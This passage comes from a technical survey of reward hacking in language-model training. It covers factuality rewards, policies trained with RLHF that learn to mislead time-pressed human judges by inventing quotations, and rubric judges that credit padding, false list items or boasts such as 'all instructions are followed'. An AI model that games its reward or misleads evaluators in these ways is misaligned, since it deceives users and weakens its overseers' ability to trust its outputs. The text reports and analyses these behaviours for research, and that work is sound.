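Only the stock openings have a fixed position, at the start of the response. The reward model scored them highly, so they are not errors it missed because of where they appeared. A repeated passage has to come after the original, which makes repetition more likely late in a text, but it could start anywhere after the first paragraph. The inserted words could appear anywhere. These patterns don't show whether the reward model was weaker in some parts of a long text than in others.

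The account also omits what happened to factual errors. The writing reward model was not designed to check facts in detail, and neither of the other two scores measured accuracy. Training of this kind does little to discourage invented statistics in sentences that read well.

Plain contradictions can also survive. One of the paper's case studies is a ghost story of about 400 words, written for a prompt that required clear logic. The narrator remembers being rocked to sleep by their mother in the first paragraph, but in the second we learn that she died giving birth to the narrator. A single story can't show that training made such contradictions more common. These two statements are in adjacent paragraphs, but in a text of 14,000 tokens they could be many pages apart.

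### Rewarding factual accuracy

An obvious response is to put accuracy into the reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the study in which training raised factual precision by 23.1 points, also records what went wrong with simpler versions of its reward. The researchers used VeriScore, a tool that splits a response into claims and checks each one against web search results. If F of a response's T claims have support, the full reward is

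R = F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μB.

The first term rewards precision and the second rewards detail. B is 1 if a language model judges the response better than one from the starting model, and 0 otherwise, so the third term rewards relevance and general quality. λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations of these terms. The win rate in the table comes from GPT-4o's comparisons of each trained model's answers with those of the starting model. All figures are averages over six benchmarks.

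| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

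The paper warns that a policy rewarded only for precision learns to write much shorter answers, since it is easier to get one fact right than fifty. But in the table, training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The "+1" in the formula, which discourages very short answers, may be the reason. A response with a single correct claim scores 0.50, while one with 24 supported claims out of 30 scores 0.77.

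The answers became less relevant. In an early experiment, the policy had to say who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Every claim could pass the check without helping the user. Zhao and colleagues concluded that errors in long biographies come mainly from a model running out of facts it knows well. This policy found more such facts by switching from Wildes to immigration law.

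The padding in this answer came after the part that addressed the question, but the judge was no weaker there. VeriScore checks claims one by one and doesn't measure their relevance anywhere in an answer. The policy exploited that omission, and the end happened to be the natural place for extra material.

Adding the relevance term brought the win rate back above 50% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. A larger weight on detail pushed the win rate below 50% again, even with the relevance term. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* takes a similar approach, combining its factual reward with a score from a general preference model and a penalty for overlong or redundant answers.

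Whether a policy learns to write more or less also depends on the reward. When the researchers built preference pairs from factual precision for Direct Preference Optimization, they kept only pairs of similar length, because the more accurate response tended to be shorter and the policy would otherwise have learned to write less. Even so, this method achieved a precision of 67.8% but a win rate of only 37.8%.

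The number of unsupported claims fell by about half when the reward combined precision and relevance. This is good evidence that a judge that checks individual claims can reduce errors in long answers instead of training the policy to hide them. The researchers used different models to check facts in training and in the final evaluation, but both models followed the same general procedure and no people checked the answers. The researchers did not report where the remaining errors were.

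### When people lack the time to check

Human judges also have limits that a policy can exploit. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when judges don't have enough time to check an answer.

In their main task, Llama-2-7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO in separate runs against two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In a second task, DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote programs and was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each one.

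People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which model produced them. For the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per question. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they approved a wrong output, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
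|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but on the reading task it left people worse than chance at spotting wrong answers. They used the full three minutes on answers from both before and after training, and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so the evaluators had not become careless.

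The reading policy learned to write more convincing arguments for whatever answer it chose. It invented quotations with precise statistics, picked passages that seemed to support the wrong answer, and stopped contradicting itself. One program from the trained coding model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but the evaluator found its mistake much more easily.

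As a check, the team also trained policies on whether the answer was correct. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled people much less often than after training on the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning alone is therefore unlikely to explain the effect.

In this study, the source passages were long and the arguments were short. A 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so nobody could check an invented quotation against all of it in three minutes. Judges with so little time can miss false claims that take a long time to verify. A person or model checking a hundred claims in a report is in a similar position, and a policy could gain from unsupported claims anywhere in the report. But Wen and colleagues did not test long responses or record where in an argument the false statements were.

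### Hacked answers of the same length

A June 2026 test shows that reward models still have serious weaknesses even when length doesn't indicate which answer is better. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,203 pairs of answers, each with a good answer and a flawed version that uses one of 13 tricks to look good. About two-thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Attorneys wrote or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini produced the flawed versions, and law students reviewed the pairs. In this part of the test, the flawed answers were on average only 1% longer.

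The team tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. On average they preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Size was a poor predictor of accuracy, since a model with 3 billion parameters did better than one with 20 billion.

One type of flawed answer left out appropriate caveats, so that an uncertain conclusion sounded certain. Of the eight reward models, one chose the properly hedged answer only 21.4% of the time, another 40.0%, and the other six between 57% and 77%. When the flawed answer responded to a related but different prompt, four of the eight did about as well as guessing, at 47% to 54%.

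A policy trained against the reward model that gives lower scores to answers with caveats could score higher by presenting guesses as facts, and removing length from the score would not change that. This is a prediction, because Liu and colleagues tested reward models but did not train policies against them.

They also proposed a repair that needs no retraining. It changes only w, the weights that turn a classifier reward model's final internal state into a score. The team took pairs in which the model had preferred the flawed answer and averaged the difference between the two internal states for each trick. They then removed the part of w that responds to those differences:

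w_new = w − αPw.

P picks out the directions associated with the tricks, and α sets the strength of the correction. On the tricks it targeted, the correction made the reward models prefer the good answer 21.1 percentage points more often. The models also improved by an average of 2.4 points on a separate benchmark, though one model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. The method requires examples of each trick, so developers have to know about a weakness before they can remove it.

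### Combining several reward models

An ensemble can catch some weaknesses that nobody has identified. The idea is that if one reward model overrates a response by accident, others probably won't. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data, with different random starting weights in the scoring layer and a different order of examples. They compared three ways to combine the scores:

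- the mean
- the lowest of the five scores
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement.

Suppose all five models give response A a 6, while response B gets four 5s and a 12. B ranks higher by mean score, at 6.4 against 6, but A ranks higher by lowest score, at 6 against 5. A also ranks higher if half the variance is subtracted from the mean, because B's variance is 7.84 and its score falls to about 2.5, while A's stays at 6.

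Coste and colleagues followed the experimental design of Gao and colleagues, with a larger reward model as the reference. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators. With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, they saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule, but they did see it under the mean when the labels were noisy.

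PPO was harder to control. The cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, preventing it required a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the final quality.

An ensemble only helps when its members disagree. Five reward models trained on the same data could all learn to favour longer responses or penalise caveats. They would then overrate the same responses, and because their scores would agree, the error would go undetected. Coste and colleagues also measured quality with another reward model, so their results would not show a weakness that model shared with the ensemble.

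Combining different kinds of judge might help more with errors at particular positions. The two judges in the needle test by Huang and colleagues were weak at different positions, so GPT-4o could catch some of the early errors that the classifier missed. Neither was at its best in the middle, so a policy trained against both could still gain more from doubtful claims there.

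## What policies learned from rubric judges: more coverage, more false claims

A single score doesn't show why a response did well, but a rubric lets researchers see which criteria a judge credited and ask better judges to check them. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this throughout training on medical and scientific questions. They found that the judge sometimes credited content that a response lacked, and that the rubric left out much of what makes an answer good. A policy could raise its score by exploiting either weakness.

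### How a rubric becomes a reward

For each criterion k, the judge sets g_k to 1 if the response meets it and to 0 otherwise. The weight w_k is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid. The reward is

R = [Σ w_k g_k over positive weights + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) over negative weights] / Σ |w_k|.

In the training data that Mahmoud and colleagues used, every rubric weight was positive. The rubrics expressed prohibitions as goals, such as containing no medically incorrect statements.

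As an example, suppose a user asks how to lower blood pressure without medication, and the rubric has 20 points:

- recommends eating less salt: 5
- recommends regular exercise: 5
- lists at least four lifestyle changes: 6
- advises the user to see a doctor: 2
- contains no false medical statements: 2

An accurate answer covers salt, exercise and alcohol, and advises seeing a doctor. It loses only the six points the rubric awards for listing four changes. The policy then adds a fourth change, falsely claiming that strong coffee with every meal lowers blood pressure.

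| Response | What the judge does | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three true items | Marks everything correctly | 14 | 0.70 |
| False fourth item added | Misses the error | 20 | 1.00 |
| False fourth item added | Notices the error but still counts the item | 18 | 0.90 |
| False fourth item added | Notices the error and doesn't count the item | 12 | 0.60 |

The false claim raises the score even when the judge identifies it as false, unless the judge also excludes it from the list count. Once the response has lost both points for accuracy, further false claims don't lower the score. The formula has no term for position, so the coffee claim earns the same credit anywhere in the answer.

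### Checking the training judge against a panel

On LongJudgeBench, rubrics made judges more accurate on some tasks and less accurate on others, so the choice of judge still matters. In separate runs, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO against a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Responses could be up to 2,000 tokens. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection written by language models.

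A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same responses on the same criteria. Their unanimous judgements determined the reference reward, which was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of scientific ones, compared with 92.1% in both fields for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-4o-mini mostly erred by giving credit that the panel refused, which it did on 19.8% of all scientific criteria.

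The team's main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of newly credited criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. Every 25 training steps, the team used 300 test prompts to find criteria that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. If these criteria have a total weight of 40 and the panel unanimously rejects criteria with a weight of 26, the rate is 65%.

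Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate in medicine under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

The rate can rise even if the policy gets no better at fooling the judge, because once the policy has met the criteria it can genuinely meet, a larger share of its new credits will be mistakes. In medicine, the reference reward shows that the policy trained under the weak judge did improve for about half of its training. The reference reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising.

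Results were similar on HealthBench, which uses medical rubrics written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports a quarter, but the scores in its table work out to a fifth.) The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still at 31.6% at step 450.

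Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. The panel also makes mistakes. The team measured how well each model agreed with medical and scientific experts by averaging its F1 scores for the criteria the experts had passed and the criteria they had failed. Panel members scored 79.4% to 81.3%, the strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) scored about 80%, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3% in medicine and 74.5% in science. By this measure, the strong judge was about as good as the models checking it, so some of the credits that the panel rejected may have been correct.

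#### The same divergence in later runs

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, with Qwen3-8B as the policy. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policy on questions from other benchmarks and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark the answers. On medical questions, the policy's score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. On scientific questions, its score from Claude fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

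Late in the science run, every response reached the length limit. The judge received these responses in full, but a response can stop mid-sentence and still contain everything the rubric requires. This kind of flaw does always occur at the end, but it is probably a side effect of answers growing longer, and the study gives no sign that the policy was hiding anything there.

### What the judges credited by mistake

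Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which a training judge gave new credit that the whole panel rejected. GPT-5.4 described what had gone wrong in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three types:

- The criterion required several things, and the judge accepted only some of them (36.0%).
- The judge credited something that the response never stated, such as a reason it only implied (34.6%).
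- The judge accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim (29.4%).

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The policies did not specialise in one weakness, unlike those that Wang and colleagues trained against a judge with a single planted bias. None of the three types concerns position, but the method was unlikely to find one that did because GPT-5.4 was instructed to describe only the logical structure of each mistake.

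*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested directly whether a response has to contain the required content to get credit. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

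The full test used 1,000 responses from training. GPT-5.5 made two edited copies of each, removing everything that met a particular criterion from one and only general statements that didn't help to meet it from the other. The judges then marked the copies as well.

| Judge | Credit kept after deleting required content | Credit kept after deleting general statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
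| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

These figures would be too high if GPT-5.5 sometimes failed to remove all of the required content. Even so, responses usually kept their credit without that content. A policy trained against such a judge gains little by asking where the patient lives. Fan and Yoon also trained Qwen3-8B against each of these judges, and the training reward rose while a panel of stronger models gave lower scores.

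If a judge credits content that is missing from the entire response, the policy can exploit this by writing general statements on the right topic anywhere in the answer. This failure is different from overlooking an error in one place.

### When the judge is strong but the rubric is incomplete

A better judge reduced these mistakes, but the policy could still score well with worse answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge, on 500 prompts. When the panel judged by the rubric, it preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. (The paper's counts of majority votes, which leave out ties, give 86.3% and 82.2%.)

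Without the rubric, the panel rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Training with the strong judge instead of GPT-4o-mini still reduced the fall in overall quality, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in the science run, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model when the judge had no rubric.

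The panel's instructions may have made the preference for the starting model look stronger. The judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but a reader who cares more about coverage might choose differently.

The preference was also weaker on HealthBench questions. There, the panel's majority preferred the starting model on 57% of the prompts where both comparisons had a clear winner, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The policy's answers to these questions had grown less, to 1.7 times their original length compared with 2.8 times.

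#### What the rubrics rewarded

To find out why the rubric favoured weaker answers, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria. Criteria that reward a response for including something, such as a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the judge to check for errors or for something the response should avoid carried 8.6%, and the remaining 1.1% fit neither group. The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench were more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on the first group and 22.5% on the second.

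During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share for safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share for criteria about errors and things to avoid fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

Criteria that require specific facts are the largest category, with almost half of the weight. A response meets them only by stating the right facts, so they don't reward false claims directly. But they do reward a policy for mentioning many things, some of which may be on the list, and the rubric deducts little for the wrong ones.

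#### Longer answers and more incorrect claims

The average medical answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose along with the total number of claims. To study the connection, the team compared responses to the same prompt from eight points in training. Comparing responses to different prompts would have been misleading, because hard questions tend to have both lower rubric scores and more errors.

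Responses that met more of the presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect was almost zero (−0.01), so the policy seems to have made more false claims mainly because it made more claims. This also helps explain the lower ratings for factual correctness, which are based on the number of incorrect claims. A response with one or two incorrect claims gets a 5, and one with five or more gets a 1, regardless of how many correct claims it contains.

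These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the rubrics to see whether the answers improved. They also did not report where in the responses the incorrect claims fell. Even if they had, an increase in late errors could be due to the answers being longer.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same problem with a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A policy trained on ordinary rubric scores won only 10.6% of comparisons with its starting model on medical questions from RubricHub, and 22.1% on HealthBench. GPT-5.4 judged the comparisons, using the same instructions as Mahmoud and colleagues.

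### A signal for when to stop training

Running three expensive judges throughout training isn't always practical. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt and have it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each response with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

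gap = average of [log π(y | prompt) − log π(y | prompt, rubric)] / (number of tokens in y).

The gap is normally negative. It approaches zero when the policy is likely to write the same answer without the rubric as it would with the rubric. Reversing its sign gives an estimate of the per-token KL divergence between the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

Responses written with the rubric in the prompt make a good target. In medicine, the starting model had a reference reward of 0.75 with the rubric and 0.25 without it. Training under the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

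In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 training steps of the reference reward's peak. Under the weak judge, the training judge's score did not help in deciding when to stop, because it kept rising until the end or almost the end.

Stopping at the right time improved the reference reward only slightly. For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak judge in medicine, stopping when the gap peaked left the reference reward at most 0.13 percentage points below its best value, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the peak of the training judge's score.

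The gap also doesn't measure what the rubric leaves out. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though the panel preferred the starting model's answers when judging without the rubric. A policy that learns to follow an incomplete rubric more closely will still appear to be improving by this measure.

### Changing the rubric during training

A rubric written before training can't cover everything the policy will do. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) add criteria during training. At each step, a language model compares responses from the current policy with responses from an earlier version and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria. Eight comparisons per prompt produce about eight new criteria after duplicates are removed.

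In one of their examples, the user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric requires the response to mention limewater turning milky. One response adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility in acid. Both get full marks under the original rubric, but comparing them could produce a criterion that separates them.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several versions of the rubrics and tested it on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that also reports a win rate corrected for length.

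| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| With fixed general criteria added | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| With criteria from comparisons with the previous policy | 55.0% | 30.4% |

With the human-written rubrics alone, the win rate rose by 16.4 points, but the gain disappeared after correction for length. With the criteria added during training, the length-corrected win rate was 2.2 to 3.3 points higher than the starting model's. Fixed general criteria did almost as well on this measure but worse on the team's other tests.

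Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to much longer work in *DR Tulu*. Their 8-billion-parameter policy searches for sources and writes research reports with citations. Before training, a language model searches the web and writes an initial rubric from what it finds. During training, it adds positive criteria for useful new information and negative criteria for unwanted behaviour. For example, a negative criterion can penalise copying passages word for word from sources, which can raise the policy's citation score.

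The team keeps the rubric short by retaining only the added criteria on which the policy's responses differ most. Training with only the initial rubric lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points compared with updating the rubric, and the difference grew as training went on. This comparison measures the overall benefit of updating, but not how much copying or other reward hacking the new criteria prevented, or whether the reports contained fewer false claims.

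Updating the rubric may matter more as the policy improves. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that over-optimisation depends mainly on how accurate the proxy reward is among the best responses. An early rubric may separate poor answers from decent ones but give the same score to a very good answer and one that only looks thorough.

#### Hiding some of the criteria

Yang and colleagues tried a simpler method that doesn't change the rubric's wording. At each training step, it ignores a random share of the criteria. It scores all responses in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time.

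Some criteria in their medical data can reward such shortcuts. For a question about the age at which children commonly get a particular elbow injury, one criterion requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, and another requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". A policy that can name only two factors can score higher by inventing a third, and it can include the phrase without explaining it.

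The table gives the average score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 between steps 400 and 600, for the policy with 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria ignored at each step | Medical questions | Scientific questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

Ignoring criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when the team ignored half the criteria, compared with 21.5 points when they ignored none. Almost every setting was run only once, so the difference of 1 or 2 points in medicine could be due to chance.

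The team also tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the responses differ. In medicine, it scored 27.0%, slightly below training with the unchanged rubric. This result seems to conflict with how Shao and colleagues select criteria, but they also keep writing new criteria, so a policy has less time to exploit any one of them.

### Penalising what the rubric leaves out

Developers can also add criteria against tricks they have already seen. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. Early in their experiments, the policy began to add statements such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the judge. They added two criteria to every rubric. One requires the response to be free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires it to be complete, without a cut-off last sentence.

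These criteria had an unusually large effect because a response earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. Boasting or stopping mid-sentence therefore lost the whole reward. In the blood pressure example, failing a two-point criterion lowers the reward by only 0.10.

He and colleagues report that the two criteria solved the problem in their experiments, and that without them the policy again produced self-praise or overlong responses. They give no counts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Overall performance on their benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, but that gain also reflects the rest of their training method, including a judge trained on human evaluations.

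The criterion about the last sentence would have caught many of the unfinished science answers in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. However, it doesn't test whether the ending is true, so a policy could meet it with a complete but false final sentence.

#### Requiring evidence for each credit

Fan and Yoon changed how the judge awards credit. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores from 0 to 1, for whether the response meets the requirement, whether the necessary content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three:

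credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

A response that scores 0.9 for seeming to meet a criterion but 0.1 for containing the required content therefore gets only 0.1 credit. The total rubric score also can't exceed a separate score for how well evidence supports the response's claims as a whole. This limit could discourage false claims that the rubric doesn't cover, if the judge notices them.

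The complete method scored 2.46 to 3.19 points higher than ordinary rubric training on the harder part of HealthBench. It also rewrites criteria, adjusts their weights and tests whether another model can answer questions from the response, so the gain doesn't come from the new credit rule alone.

#### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

Ryu and colleagues deal more directly with extra and false claims. They split the response into units of about one sentence. A language model judges whether each unit is factually correct and whether it contributes enough to the rubric to be necessary. Units that repeat the same point share the credit for it, so padding is less likely to count as necessary. Precision P is the share of units that are both necessary and correct, recall R is the ordinary rubric score, and the reward combines them:

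reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R).

A β above 1 gives more weight to recall, and a β below 1 gives more weight to precision.

With this reward, the policy's win rate against its starting model rose from 10.6% to 68.0% on the medical questions and from 22.1% to 74.1% on HealthBench. Its responses covered about as much of the rubric as before but were shorter by a factor of 2.6. The instructions for these comparisons favour short, accurate answers, but the team reports that the trained policy also beat its starting model under other instructions.

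In the blood pressure example, suppose the three lifestyle changes and the advice to see a doctor take one sentence each. Suppose also that the judge considers every sentence necessary and notices false claims, but still counts a false item towards the list. With β = 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Response | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four true sentences | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
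| One false sentence added | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Two false sentences added | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The first false claim still raises the reward slightly because it completes the list, but the second now lowers it. If the judge misses the first false claim, precision and recall are both 1, and the response gets the maximum reward, as it did with the ordinary rubric.

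## Judges that score each step, and how combining the scores creates blind spots

Ryu and colleagues' judge checks every sentence, but the policy gets only one score for the whole response. With a process reward model, training can reward the sound steps of a solution and penalise the faulty one. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that long tasks need this kind of feedback, because they tend to fail when nobody catches or reverses a single early mistake.

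Developers still need a rule for combining the step scores, either to compare whole solutions or to decide how much credit each step gets. The rule can prevent errors that the judge has detected from affecting the result.

### What a step score measures

The step labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, a widely used dataset of mathematical solutions. Monte Carlo estimation is cheaper and needs only the correct final answer. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the label records whether, or how often, it reaches that answer. A judge trained on human labels therefore estimates whether a step is correct, while a judge trained on Monte Carlo labels estimates the chance of reaching the correct answer from that step.

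A model sometimes reaches the right answer through a wrong step. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by 12 language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to the hardest set contained a faulty step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared judges trained on each kind of label. They tested them on ProcessBench, where a judge must name the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and on correct ones. A judge trained on 264,000 human-labelled examples scored 56.5, and one trained on 860,000 Monte Carlo-labelled examples scored 40.1.

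### The same scores under different rules

Suppose a judge scores four steps 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95. It probably considers the second step wrong. The last score is 0.95, the minimum is 0.2, the mean is 0.74 and the product is 0.15. The table shows how these four values change with the response.

| Response | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Mean | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One early error | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
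| Error at the end instead | 0.9, 0.9, 0.95, 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.15 | 2.95 |
| Second error added | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| Early error, then four extra steps | 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.95, then 0.9 four times | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 6.55 |
| One harmless sentence | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

#### The last score

Moving the error from the second step to the end lowers only the last score, from 0.95 to 0.2. A rule that uses only the last step's score can therefore give a high score to a response with an early mistake, even when the judge gave the mistaken step a low score.

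Using the last score makes more sense for judges trained on Monte Carlo labels. Such a judge has the whole solution as input when it scores the final step, so that score can reflect every step. The scores for different steps also overlap, so multiplying them would count the same uncertainty several times. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that the last score worked best for these judges, while the minimum and the product worked better for judges trained on human labels or on another model's verdicts. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) had reported a similar difference.

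The last step of a long report is just its last paragraph, and the report may not have a final answer to check. A sound conclusion is also only weak evidence that the earlier claims are true.

#### The first error and the worst error

ProcessBench labels only the first error because later steps are hard to classify. If a solution wrongly finds that x is 2, the next step may follow correctly from that value but still be part of a wrong solution. For similar reasons, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues removed every step after the first error from their Monte Carlo training data.

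One wrong step can ruin a proof, so little is lost by counting only the first error. But many claims in a report are independent. If a report gives a false date on page one and an invented statistic on page five, this rule adds no penalty for the statistic. Taking the minimum score has a similar weakness. In the third row of the table, the minimum stays at 0.2 after the second error.

This removes the pressure to avoid further errors once a response contains a bad one, but it doesn't reward the policy for adding them.

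The product does fall when a second step gets a low score. Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, give it a precise meaning. Let h(t) be the probability that step t goes wrong, given that all the earlier steps were right. The probability that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is then

S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

They give each step the reward log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to log S. If the four scores in the example are the values of 1 − h(t), the rewards are about −0.11, −1.61, −0.11 and −0.05, and the second step accounts for most of the penalty. But h(t) is defined only for a solution that has been right so far, so this method also has no clear way to score steps that come after an error.

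#### Length and the choice of rule

Adding a step with a positive score always raises the sum, never raises the minimum, and lowers the product unless the step scores a perfect 1. The sum therefore favours many steps, while the minimum and product favour few. An extra step can raise or lower the mean. In the table, four good extra steps raise it from 0.74 to 0.82 without correcting the error.

Developers have tried all of these. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) tested the maximum, on the idea that one decisive step might be enough. In the example the maximum is 0.95, so the error doesn't affect the combined score, wherever it occurs. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step judges to subjects beyond mathematics, considers the minimum, the last score and the average. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for some judges and the minimum for others.

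In practice, taking the minimum score across all steps may also often give the same result as using only the final step's score. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found that four publicly available judges gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses.

### Adding up the scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with PPO on mathematical questions. The reward combined the sum of the step scores with a bonus of 5 for a correct final answer.

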